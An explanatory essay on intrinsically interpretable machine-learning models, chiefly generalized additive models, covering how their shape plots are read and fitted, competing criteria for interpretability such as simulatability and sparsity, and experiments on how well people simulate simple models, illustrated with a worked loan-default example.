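# Criteria for intrinsic interpretability and the checking of additive models by their plots

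## Intrinsic interpretability and additive models

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to data. It takes in features, such as a loan applicant's income and age, and returns a prediction, such as the probability that the applicant will default. Some models have *intrinsic interpretability*, which means their structure is simple enough for a person to understand without a separate method to explain it. For example, a linear regression is a list of weights, and a small decision tree is a handful of yes-or-no questions. Researchers call deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees black boxes because they combine their inputs in so many steps that nobody can follow the function by reading it.

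The usual remedy for a black box is *post-hoc explanation*, in which a second method gives an approximate account of the model's behaviour after training. Two common methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's outputs around a single case, and SHAP, which estimates how much each feature moved a prediction away from a baseline. *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) points out that intrinsic interpretability also aims to give people insight into a model but takes the opposite approach. It restricts the model until users can analyse its function themselves, whereas post-hoc explanation generally leaves the model unchanged and adds a simplifying layer on top.

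### Why some researchers avoid post-hoc explanation

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for intrinsic interpretability in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, with decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment in mind. Her central argument is that a separate explanation can't have perfect fidelity to the black box. If it matched the black box everywhere, it would be just as good a model, and nobody would need the black box. A user who knows that an explanation is right in 90 per cent of cases still doesn't know which cases it gets wrong.

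An approximation that matches a model's predictions may still use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to approximate COMPAS, found that race mattered in the approximation, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this was a mistake. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an approximation can use race even if COMPAS does not.

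Some of her other arguments are more practical. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who can't see inside the model may not know to allow for that. It also needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, most questionnaires will contain an error. (This second complaint is really about the number of inputs. A perfectly readable model with 130 features would have the same problem.)

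Rudin also calls it a myth that a readable model must predict worse, at least for structured data with meaningful features. She cites a model of three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, that was as accurate as COMPAS. Measurements mostly support her, though readable models are sometimes less accurate. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, in *Neural Additive Models* (2020), compared two kinds of additive model, the readable class described below, with black boxes. On deaths in intensive care, the additive models scored 0.830 and 0.835 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and the best black box scored 0.844. The gap was wider on Californian house prices, where the better additive model's error was 13 per cent above that of an unrestricted neural network.

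Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, do not require models to be interpretable in low-stakes uses such as advertising. In their view, an interpretable model lets users decide whether to trust it, and users may well decide not to.

### The additive form

An additive model, short for *generalized additive model* or GAM, is more flexible than a linear regression but keeps its basic layout. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced the class in the 1980s. It has the form

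g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)

where y is the quantity to predict, E[y] is its expected value given the features x1 to xn, and b is a constant, the intercept. Each f is a *shape function*, which turns the value of one feature into that feature's contribution to the prediction. If every shape function is a straight line, the formula reduces to a generalised linear model such as logistic regression. The additive model lets the lines bend, but each one still depends on a single feature.

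The remaining symbol, g, is the *link function*, a fixed transformation between the sum of contributions and the predicted quantity. It keeps predictions within a permitted range, as Wood (2020) explains in *Inference and computation with generalized additive models and their extensions*. A sum of contributions can be any number, but a probability p has to lie between 0 and 1. The usual link for probabilities is the logit, or log-odds, g(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Its inverse, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), converts a sum s back to a probability. When y is an ordinary quantity such as a price, the link can leave the sum unchanged.

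Suppose a bank has an additive model of loan default with three features and an intercept of −2.0. For one applicant, income contributes +0.6, debt ratio +0.9 and age −0.1. The sum is

−2.0 + 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.1 = −0.6

and the predicted probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^0.6) = 0.354. A loan officer can check this with a pocket calculator and can see that the debt ratio did the most to raise the risk. The three contributions are also the actual steps of the calculation, whereas a post-hoc method would have had to estimate them.

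Contributions add up on the log-odds scale, so a feature's contribution doesn't depend on the other features, but its effect on the probability does. Without the +0.9 for debt ratio, this applicant's sum would be −1.5 and the probability 0.182, so the debt ratio adds about 17 percentage points. For an applicant whose other terms came to −4.0, the same +0.9 would move the probability from 0.018 to 0.043, or 2.5 points.

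Different sets of curves can produce the same predictions. For example, adding 5 to every value of the income curve and subtracting 5 from every value of the debt curve changes both plots but no prediction. Modellers remove this ambiguity by *centring*, which means shifting each curve so that its average over the data is zero and adjusting the intercept to compensate. A contribution of zero is then the average for that feature. The applicant's −0.1 for age is slightly below the average contribution of age in the bank's data, and an applicant with three contributions of zero would have a default probability of 0.119, from the intercept alone. Agarwal and colleagues mention that centring also lets a modeller delete a curve without biasing the predictions.

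Separate curves can't capture some patterns. For example, a high debt ratio might matter far more at a low income than at a high one. To capture this, a modeller can add *pairwise interactions*, terms of the form fij(xi, xj) that depend on two features at once. The resulting model is called a GA2M. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, fitted the same kind of additive model to hourly bicycle rentals with and without interactions, and the interactions cut the error from 99.8 to 49.4. Terms with three or more features are mathematically possible, but Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, stop at two because people would need abstract visualisation tools to make sense of anything higher.

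### How to read the plots

A *shape plot* is the graph of one shape function, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. To explain the loan applicant's score, the officer finds her debt ratio on the horizontal axis, goes up to the curve and reads off +0.9. A feature raises the prediction relative to its average contribution where the curve is above zero, and lowers it where the curve is below zero. Where the curve is flat, differences in the feature's value don't affect the prediction. For a categorical feature, such as marital status, the plot is a bar chart.

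In *GAMI-Net*, Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020) present a bicycle-rental model whose shape-plot for hour of day is easy to read. It has two peaks, near 8 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon, which are the rush hours. They also compute each term's overall importance by dividing the variance of its contributions across the data by the total for all terms. Hour of day accounts for 39.2 per cent. The calculation takes account of where the data lie, which people reading a plot tend not to do. A tall spike that applies to four customers looks important but hardly affects the model's predictions as a whole.

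For the same reason, a good shape plot also shows how much data supports each part of the curve. Agarwal and colleagues shade the background darker where there are more cases. They also train several networks and overlay the curves to show where the networks' estimates differ. Plots of the older, spline-based models usually include a shaded uncertainty band, such as the 95 per cent credible intervals in *Gratia* (Simpson, 2024). Wood cautions that these bands have about the right coverage on average over the whole curve, but can be too narrow or too wide at any particular point.

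A pairwise interaction is plotted as a *heat map*, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution of each combination of values. If the bank's model had an interaction between income and debt ratio, the officer would find the applicant's square on the map and add a fourth number to the sum. In a GA2M the map normally shows only what the two separate curves leave over, so to judge the joint effect of income and debt ratio she has to add the map's value to the values on both curves. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, accept that adding interactions gains accuracy but loses some interpretability, because interactions are harder to visualise.

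Sometimes the fitting procedure shrinks an interaction to zero, so it needs no map. Wood modelled the risk of retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in diabetics from three features: duration of the disease, body mass index and glycosylated haemoglobin, a blood measure. He allowed a curve for each feature and an interaction for each pair. Two of the interactions shrank to zero, and the haemoglobin curve was almost a straight line.

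### Four ways to obtain the curves

The additive formula does not specify how to find the shape functions. Different methods produce visibly different plots, so part of what a reader sees in a curve comes from the method.

**Splines.** The traditional method builds each curve as a weighted sum of simple fixed curves, called basis functions. With enough of them the sum could pass through every data point, noise included, so the fitting procedure charges a price for wiggliness. It looks for the weights that maximise

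(fit to the data) − (λ/2) ∫ f''(x)² dx

The integral adds up the squared second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends. It is zero for a straight line and large for a curve that keeps changing direction. The smoothing parameter λ sets how heavily bending is penalised relative to poor fit. At λ = 0 the curve may wiggle freely, and as λ grows it approaches a straight line. Software normally estimates λ from the data, for example by checking how well the curve predicts points left out of the fit. Because the procedure penalises bending, spline curves look smooth, but they may also smooth over a real jump.

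**Explainable boosting machines.** An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from many small decision trees. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a training process that visits the features in rotation. At each visit, it uses that one feature to fit a small tree to the remaining error, then adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve. The fraction is small so that the order of the features won't matter. The accompanying software, also called InterpretML, uses trees with two leaves by default. Each tree makes a single cut, with one value on the left and another on the right, and adding thousands of them together produces a curve made of steps. The finished curve is a lookup table with one score per interval. InterpretML's *EBM Internals* gives a small example in which cuts at 7.5 and 8.5 leave three flat steps. Real models can have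 many more, and *ebm*, the version for the R programming language, allows up to 1,024 intervals per feature by default. EBM curves are therefore good at representing sudden thresholds, but they also show smooth relationships as steps.

A neural additive model (NAM) gives each feature its own small neural network and trains all the networks together. Agarwal and colleagues found that ordinary networks, built from ReLU units, have difficulty fitting jumps. They tested this on artificial data with 100 evenly spaced points, each assigned its own random probability, so that the correct output jumps from point to point. A network of 1,024 ReLU units fit a fairly smooth curve through the middle of the points. They then designed a different unit, the ExU, which computes h(x) = f(e^w (x − c)), where f is the unit's activation function and training adjusts w and c. Because w is an exponent, a small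 change in w changes the slope a lot, and a network of ExU units followed the jumps much more closely. A NAM's curves can therefore look smooth or jagged depending on the units its designer picks. On the intensive-care data, the two kinds of unit gave visibly different curves but about the same accuracy, 0.829.

**GAMI-Net**, by Yang and colleagues, also uses one small network per term, but it includes pairwise interactions and limits which terms are kept. Training has three stages. The first fits all the single-feature curves and drops those that add little accuracy on held-out data. The second fits up to 20 interactions to the remaining error and prunes them in the same way, considering only pairs in which at least one feature kept its own curve. The third retrains the remaining terms. During the last two stages, a penalty discourages each interaction from overlapping with the curves of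 its two features, because the same effect could otherwise be assigned to either the interaction or the curves. With the default ReLU units, each curve is made of connected straight segments, so it can have corners but no jumps. Hyperbolic tangent units give rounder curves.

### From a plot to an understood model

Agarwal and colleagues stress that the plots of an additive model describe exactly how it computes a prediction, and they conclude that a decision-maker can easily interpret the model. The first claim is correct and answers Rudin's objection about fidelity. The second claim needs separate evidence, because an exact plot can still be too complicated for anyone to understand.

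Koike thinks this happens often. He describes the interaction maps of EBMs and of NODE-GAM, a related neural method, as so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them meaningfully or check them against what they know about the subject. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) worry instead that the additive form can work as a "seal of interpretability" even though quite different sets of curves may predict almost equally well. If they are right, a reader could follow every curve in a model and still draw the wrong conclusion about the data.

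The loan officer is well placed to explain how the applicant's 0.354 came about, but it is less clear that she understands the model. She may not know whether the debt curve has a sensible shape at ratios she rarely sees, and she may miss a mistake if the bank gives her thirty curves to approve instead of three. Researchers have proposed criteria for interpretability, such as sparsity and smoothness, partly so that they can test whether a model is interpretable instead of just labeling it so. An additive model can be plotted, but establishing that anyone understands it from the plots takes evidence about both the curves and the people who read them.

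## The proposed criteria and how they are scored

Most of the criteria for interpretability come from three lists. The shortest is in Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). *Simulatability* applies to the whole model and means that a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training procedure. Lipton's example is the linear model, for which training provably ends in a unique solution. Deep neural networks have no comparable guarantee.

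The bank's three-feature loan model is simulatable, because the officer can reproduce the 0.354 on a calculator. It is decomposable if she knows what each feature and curve means. Whether it is algorithmically transparent depends on how the bank fitted the curves. If the bank used a NAM, the model does not meet this criterion, however clear the plots are.

Later authors use Lipton's terms, but not always in his sense. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta et al., 2019) treats the three as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions. If the bank renamed its features V1, V2 and V3, the officer could still do the sum, but its parts would mean nothing to her. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also uses Lipton's terms to sort models, but takes algorithmic transparency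 to mean that the mathematics from input to output is open to scrutiny. That is a property of the finished model, and a neural network with published weights would arguably have it.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, list five ways to build interpretability into a model. One is *sparsity*, or limiting the number of non-zero parameters. They also include simulatability, but specify that the person doing the simulating should be the one who needs the interpretation. *Modularity* means that a person can interpret a meaningful portion of the prediction process independently of the rest, and additive models are one of their examples. The last two ways are to design informative input features from knowledge of the subject and to have an algorithm construct them. In one of their cases, researchers worked with climate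 scientists to find three features that were enough to tell cloud from ice in Arctic satellite images.

Murdoch and colleagues think modular models are harder to understand than sparse or simulatable ones. So on their view, an additive form is fairly weak grounds for calling a model interpretable unless the model is also small.

*Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021) has the longest list, with eight characteristics. They are additivity, sparsity, linearity, smoothness, monotonicity, visualizability, projection and segmentation. *Projection* means merging several features into one weighted sum before drawing a curve, and *segmentation* means dividing the data into groups that each have their own effects. Sudjianto and Zhang both worked on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, and US regulators expect banks to check that their models are conceptually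 sound. The table matches the three lists by subject.

| Subject | Lipton | Murdoch and colleagues | Sudjianto and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the whole model | simulatability | simulatability | no entry |
| Reading the parts separately | decomposability | modularity | additivity, visualizability |
| Number of parts | part of simulatability | sparsity | sparsity, segmentation |
| Shape of each effect | no entry | no entry | linearity, smoothness, monotonicity |
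| Meaning of the inputs | part of decomposability | two kinds of feature engineering | projection |
| Training procedure | algorithmic transparency | no entry | no entry |

All three lists favour models with few parts that a person can read separately. Only Sudjianto and Zhang include the shape of an effect. Its absence from the other two lists is a serious gap for additive models, because two loan models with the same three features could differ only in their curves. The older lists may leave shape out because a weight or an if-then rule has none.

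### The four-star template

Sudjianto and Zhang say that interpretability has no common quantitative measure, so they offer a qualitative template instead. They give a type of model one to four stars on each characteristic:

- Four stars: the model satisfies the constraint automatically.
- Three stars: the modeller can easily impose it.
- Two stars: the modeller can impose it roughly.
- One star: the model cannot satisfy it.

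Each characteristic has a local rating, for understanding a single case or a small neighbourhood of cases, and a global rating, for understanding the model's behaviour on the whole dataset. Sudjianto and Zhang demonstrate the template on generalised linear models and give them the following global ratings.

| Characteristic | Question | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity | Does the model add up separate effects? | 4 |
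| Sparsity | Can the modeller keep features or components few? | 3 |
| Linearity | Are the effects straight lines? | 4 |
| Smoothness | Are the effects continuous and smooth? | 4 |
| Monotonicity | Can the modeller make effects only rise or only fall? | 3 |
| Visualizability | Can a person see the effects directly in a plot? | 4 |
| Projection | How does the model combine features? | not applicable |
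| Segmentation | How does the model divide the data? | not applicable |

The score for monotonicity is three stars, probably because Sudjianto and Zhang want effects to run in the direction experts expect. A straight line never changes direction, but it can slope the wrong way, and the modeller then has to constrain the sign of its slope.

The template ends with an overall rating. Linear models get 4 stars both locally and globally. Additive models get 3.5 on both, as does GAMI-Net, even though it adds pairwise interactions. Decision trees get 4 stars locally but only 2.5 globally, presumably because it is easier to follow one applicant down one branch than to keep all the branches in mind.

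Sudjianto and Zhang give no formula for the overall rating. The six ratings for linear models average 3.67, which would round to 3.5 on a scale of half stars and put linear models level with additive ones, so the overall rating of 4 for linear models is a judgement. The characteristics also overlap, since any straight line is smooth, and a linear model gets four stars for both linearity and smoothness.

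A bigger problem is that the stars rate types of model rather than individual fitted models. An additive model gets 3.5 stars whether it has three gently bending curves or thirty that zigzag throughout. A linear model with 500 features gets 4 stars, although Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning – A Brief History, State-of-the-Art and Challenges*, point out that linear models with hundreds of features and complex interactions are no longer very interpretable. A model can also get three stars for sparsity without being sparse, because those stars mean only that the modeller could easily have made it sparse.

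Sudjianto and Zhang's own case study shows how much a type rating can miss. They trained a small neural network with ReLU units on 16,000 mortgage loans to predict default. Such a network is equivalent to a set of linear models, each applying in its own region of the data, and this one had 62 regions. Fourteen of them contained only one loan or only loans with the same outcome. They merged the regions into three, and the score on test data rose slightly, from 0.832 to 0.839, where 1 is perfect. Three linear models are much easier to study than 62, but a rating for ReLU networks as a type doesn't reflect this improvement.

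The template also seems generous in giving 3 stars to the enhanced explainable neural network (ExNN), which Sudjianto, Zhang and a colleague designed. An ExNN's curves are plotted over weighted sums of features. Zschech and colleagues trained one on census data and found its plots hardly interpretable when many features were involved. The template makes more sense as a design aid, which is largely how its authors present it, because a modeller can use it to see which constraints can be imposed on a given type of model.

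### Counting features, interactions and non-monotone effects

Scoring the fitted model avoids the problem of rating a whole type of model. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Schneider, Bischl and Thomas, 2023) defines three measures for a prediction function f with p available features. All three range from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

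- **NF**, the share of features used. A feature counts if changing its value, with everything else fixed, can change the prediction. NF is the number of such features divided by p.
- **NI**, the share of interacting pairs. Features j and k do not interact if f is the sum of one function that leaves out j and another that leaves out k. NI is the number of pairs for which no such split exists, divided by the number of possible pairs, p(p − 1)/2.
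- **NNM**, the share of non-monotone features. A feature counts if raising its value sometimes raises the prediction and sometimes lowers it. NNM is the number of such features divided by p.

Suppose the bank has data on five features: income, debt ratio, age, late payments and years at the current address. Its new model ignores the address, has a curve for each of the other four, and includes one interaction, between income and debt ratio. For every applicant, the predicted risk falls with income and rises with debt ratio and late payments. The age curve falls until 50 and then rises. The scores are

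NF = 4/5 = 0.8

NI = 1/10 = 0.1

NNM = 1/5 = 0.2

These scores are for the log-odds scale, but Schneider and colleagues also allow f to be a probability. On the probability scale, each feature's effect depends on all the others, so all six pairs among the four features interact and NI rises to 0.6 for the same model. NF and NNM stay the same because a higher sum always means a higher probability.

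Schneider and colleagues also treat interaction as transitive, to penalise terms with three or more features. If the bank added an interaction between debt ratio and age, they would count income and age as a third interacting pair. NI on the log-odds scale would then be 0.3 instead of 0.2, even though a GA2M would have only two heat maps.

The NNM count does not reflect how many times a curve turns. A curve that turns once and a curve that turns forty times both add one to the count, so a jagged age curve would leave the bank's score at 0.2. Schneider and colleagues mention that Christoph Molnar and others had earlier proposed a set of measures that included the complexity of each feature's main effect. The three measures also depend only on the model's predictions, so a black box that computed the same function would get the same scores. Schneider and colleagues warn that a model with low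 scores can still be complex and need not be intrinsically interpretable, though they expect it to be easier to interpret, for example with a post-hoc method.

They used the measures to search for models that combine high accuracy with low scores, and compared the results with EBMs and other methods on 20 classification tasks. On average, the search found a model that dominated the EBM in about 46 per cent of runs, meaning that the model was at least as good on accuracy and all three measures, and better on at least one.

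This result depends partly on how they scored the EBMs. They set NF to 1 for every EBM, because EBM training visits all the features. They also set NNM to 1, because EBMs did not let the modeller impose monotonicity. Even an EBM whose curves all rose steadily would have had the worst possible NNM. Another model that matched an EBM on accuracy and interactions could therefore dominate it by leaving out a single feature.

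Schneider and colleagues did this because testing an arbitrary model for monotonicity can give wrong answers, and banks, for instance, often need a guarantee. But an additive model like the EBM largely avoids this difficulty. If it has no interactions, a computer can check the direction of each curve exactly from its table of scores. So the experiment scored a type of model, much as the star template does, although the definition of NNM describes a fitted model.

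Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, propose separate complexity measures for different families of model. For decision trees they count levels, nodes and leaves, and for sets of rules they count the rules and the conditions in each. For linear models they use the number of non-zero weights, the overall size of the weights, or both. They place additive models in the same family as linear models and say that nonlinear curves and interactions add complexity, but they give no formula for how much. The size of the weights would not work as a measure for additive models, because each curve in their notation has a weight in front of it, and a modeller could halve the weight and double the curve without changing any prediction.

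### The class, the fitted model and the reader

A criterion can describe a class of models, one fitted model, or a person who reads the model. "Additive models are interpretable" describes a class. Rudin and colleagues, for example, call the standard additive form interpretable because it combines functions of one feature each. "This model uses four features" describes a fitted model. "The loan officer can tell what the model will predict if the applicant's debt falls" describes a reader, and might be true of the officer but not of the applicant.

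Lipton argues that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable as classes, since a large enough example of any of them could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also wants anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which definition they mean. His criterion of simulatability depends on both the fitted model and the reader, because the time a calculation takes varies with its length and with who does it.

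Researchers disagree about whether the definition of interpretability should include the reader. Zschech and colleagues define it as a model's capacity to produce "objectively comprehensible outputs" and explicitly set aside subjective perception. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, consider it a latent property that researchers cannot manipulate or measure directly. Researchers can change things that may influence it, such as the number of features, whether the model's internals are visible, or the user interface. They can then measure whether people follow the model's predictions, can simulate them, or notice its mistakes.

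The objective view has practical advantages because a bank can count features and interactions without recruiting test readers, and it will get the same count each time. But it is hard to see how an output could be comprehensible without being comprehensible to someone. Zschech and colleagues assessed interpretability by looking at the plots, so when they report that their NAM was too jagged to give comprehensible plots, they are making a human judgement, though probably a correct one.

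Measuring how well people understand a model is also difficult. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no standard protocol exists for measuring *simulatability* or decomposability. Results will also vary with the reader and the task. Murdoch and colleagues account for this by asking both how accurately an interpretation describes what the model learned and, separately, whether it is *relevant*, meaning that it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. A doctor diagnosing one patient needs a very different kind of insight from an engineer checking a model for discrimination.

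The dispute would matter little in practice if the formal scores reliably predicted what people can do with a model. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, describe a scheme by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim that sorts evaluations by how directly they involve people. In the most direct tests, experts do their real task, as when doctors make diagnoses with the model's help. Cheaper tests give lay people a simplified task. The cheapest use a mathematical proxy and no people, and Marcinkevičs and Vogt report that finding good proxies is an open problem. The three counts are such proxies, and the stars serve a similar purpose. They may well be good ones, but showing that takes evidence from readers, which defining interpretability as objective doesn't provide.

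### Why simple models are understandable

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, asks, as a philosopher, what people grasp when they understand a simple model. He considers only their understanding of the function that a trained model computes, not whether that function describes the world correctly. On his account, people grasp a function to the extent that they can do things with it, such as work out how a change in the input would change the output, or anticipate its general behaviour from a picture without calculating. A feeling of understanding isn't enough, and others should be able to teach, acquire and check the skill. This is a middle position in the dispute about definitions, since it defines understanding by what the reader can do but doesn't rely on the reader's own impression.

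Räz then looks for a mathematical property shared by linear models and small decision trees, which most researchers regard as highly interpretable, but doesn't find a useful one. Small trees are generally not linear, smooth, continuous or monotone. The only functions in both families are constants, which return the same prediction for everyone.

He concludes that people understand a linear model through the form of its equation and a tree through the way it divides up the cases. In a linear model, each feature contributes separately and has the same effect everywhere, so anyone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them. A tree's prediction in one branch reveals nothing about its prediction in the next, but the diagram makes the division easy to follow.

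If Räz is right, smoothness and monotonicity can't be requirements for interpretability in general, because a small tree is interpretable without them. They could still make an additive model easier to read. His analysis also suggests why it is hard to justify combining criteria into one score. He discusses MARS, a method that builds a model from sums and products of bent lines, then prunes it using a score that penalises both the number of variables and the number of splits. Räz regards these as two different kinds of simplicity and finds no theoretical justification for how the method weighs one against the other. Sudjianto and Zhang's overall star rating, which combines eight characteristics, has the same problem.

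Additive models are closer to linear ones. Räz argues that people understand them in two stages. First they grasp the additive form, which then allows them to study the plot of each feature separately. Unlike in a linear model, the effect of a feature need not be uniform across its range. The officer cannot infer the slope of the bank's debt curve at a ratio of 0.8 from its slope at 0.3, so she has to look at the whole curve.

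Räz also treats interpretability as a matter of degree and holds that it declines as the number of inputs grows. This suits additive models better than a yes-or-no label, because each extra curve, and each extra turn in a curve, gives the officer more to take in at the second stage, even though the model is still additive.

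## Simulatability and decomposability

An additive model with fifty curves can be decomposable but hard to simulate. Decomposability requires only that each part make sense on its own. Simulatability requires that a person be able to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Lipton also mentions a stricter standard for simulatability, that a person can contemplate the entire model at once.

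Suppose the bank replaces its three-feature loan model with one that has fifty features, all familiar quantities such as the number of credit cards. The loan officer can still open the plot for debt ratio and see what that feature contributes, as easily as before. Some shape plots may be harder to interpret than others (*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, 2024), but that is true of a model of any size. To reproduce a prediction, however, she has to read fifty plots, add fifty contributions to the intercept and convert the sum to a probability. The model is decomposable, but it is hard to call it simulatable when reading the plots alone takes more than eight minutes, at ten seconds each.

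Her small errors would also add up. Suppose each reading is typically off by 0.05, too high as often as too low. With three curves, the sum would typically be off by about 0.09, which could turn a true probability of 0.354 into 0.37. With fifty curves, it would typically be off by about 0.35, which could turn 0.354 into 0.44. A table of exact scores would remove these errors, but the officer would still have fifty numbers to add, and if she used a spreadsheet, the computer would be simulating the model for her.

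*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, likewise classes EBMs and IGANN (a neural additive method) as decomposable and small decision trees as simulatable.

Decomposability has limits, though, because a feature's contribution can depend on which other features are in the model. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Presumably this is because frail people are more likely to get vaccinated, so vaccination stands in for frailty when the model has no better measure of it. The officer can say what the debt curve contributes in the fifty-feature model, but she shouldn't expect the same curve in the three-feature one. Interactions make a feature's contribution harder still to understand.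 If debt ratio appears in six heat maps, she needs all six as well as the debt curve to understand what it does.

### How small is small enough

Lipton gives no figure for "reasonable time". He concedes that the term is subjective, but thinks human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since three orders of magnitude separate a model with three curves from one with 3,000.

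A strict limit would accept only a linear model with two variables or a decision tree of depth two. Most people could hold either in mind, since the linear model has two weights and an intercept, and the tree has at most four leaves. The limits on variables and depth also roughly agree for additive models. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explains how to convert an additive model with step-shaped curves into a decision tree that has several branches per question and is no deeper than the number of curves. Two curves therefore give a tree of depth two, with up to 16 leaves if each curve has four steps. The tree for fifty such curves could have about 10^30 leaves, so the additive form is far more compact.

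Researchers who need usable models set looser limits. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* caps the depth of its trees at between two and six. A tree of depth six can contain 63 questions and 64 leaves, but any one case passes through only six questions. For this reason, Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and one on the length of a single calculation. A tree that is too large to simulate as a whole can still make predictions that are short enough to follow. Additive models don't have this advantage, because every prediction uses every curve.

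The same comparison also classes symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula, as simulatable. Its settings allowed formulas with up to 70 elements, counting each number, variable and operation, and the operations included logarithms and sines. The selected formulas were short, but the limit would allow equations that few people could work through by hand.

A fixed limit also ignores differences between readers. Honegger (2018) notes in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* that interpretability depends partly on outside factors such as the user's experience. An underwriter who has worked with the same eight curves for a year may know them by heart, while a new colleague would have to look up every value. A better approach is to give people a model and see what they can do with it.

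### Predicting an output and predicting a change

Such tests commonly use two kinds of task. In *forward simulation*, a person sees the model and a case and tries to predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person already knows the output for a case and tries to predict the output after a particular change to that case.

The loan officer did a forward simulation when she added the three contributions to the intercept and arrived at 0.354. Now suppose the applicant asks what would happen if she paid off some of her debt. The officer finds the lower debt ratio on the horizontal axis and reads off a contribution of −0.4 instead of +0.9. The new sum is

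−2.0 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −1.9

and the probability of default falls to 1 / (1 + e^1.9) = 0.130.

She needed only one curve to answer, and would need only one in the fifty-feature model too. If the computer gives her the original probability, she can recover the original sum as ln(0.354 / 0.646) = −0.6 and subtract 1.3. So a model can be too large for forward simulation and still allow counterfactual simulation, at least for changes to one or two features. Decomposability may well be enough for an applicant who wants to know how she could change her score.

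Interactions make this harder, because a change in debt ratio also changes the value on every heat map that includes it, and with fifty features there could be 49 of those. If the applicant sold a rental flat to pay off the debt, her income would fall as well, and the officer would have to read two curves. Simulation also shows only how the model's prediction would change, and can't establish whether the applicant would really become less likely to default.

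### What people managed in experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested forward simulation in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. There were four groups, because the model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. The first two experiments added a fifth group with no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, with all eight features listed, and the two models gave identical rounded predictions, so the four groups with a model differed only in how it was presented.

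The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. A one-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet therefore came to

350,000 + 750,000 − 260,000 = $840,000

which participants saw rounded to the nearest $100,000. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, each participant practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, participants with a model first guessed its prediction, then saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

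People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, with a lower average error than the other groups (t = −12.06, p < 0.001). People who saw all eight weights did worst, worse than even the groups that saw no weights (t = 7.96 against the other three groups together, p < 0.001). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same pattern (t = −10.41 and 7.23).

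This result counts against assuming that every linear model is simulatable. Eight weights are few by the standards of machine learning, yet showing them seems to have made people worse at predicting the model's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not plan the comparison for the eight-weight group in advance, but the result was the same in both experiments. They also note that the eight-feature model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, to allow for its correlation with the number of bedrooms, and that this may have confused some participants. If so, part of the difficulty was decomposability, since one of the weights made no intuitive sense.

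There is some evidence that people can learn a very small model by heart. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated the price of each new apartment before they saw the model's prediction. Those who had seen the model's two weights gave estimates closer to its prediction than other participants did, probably because they had started to use the weights themselves.

Being able to simulate the model did not make people better at using it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two weights followed the predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box (p = 0.5), although most would have done better by copying the model. Seeing the weights also did not help people catch the model's mistakes. Both models gave a price of about $1.5 million for an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The error is visible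 in the weights, which add $350,000 for each extra bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Yet people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003).

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the odd apartment because the numbers overloaded them with information. Their fourth experiment, with 800 people, supports this. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the researchers no longer found a significant difference between people who saw the weights and people who did not. A modeller inspecting the weights at leisure might do much better than these participants, who were lay people pricing one apartment after another. The researchers themselves used the weights to design apartments that the model would misprice.

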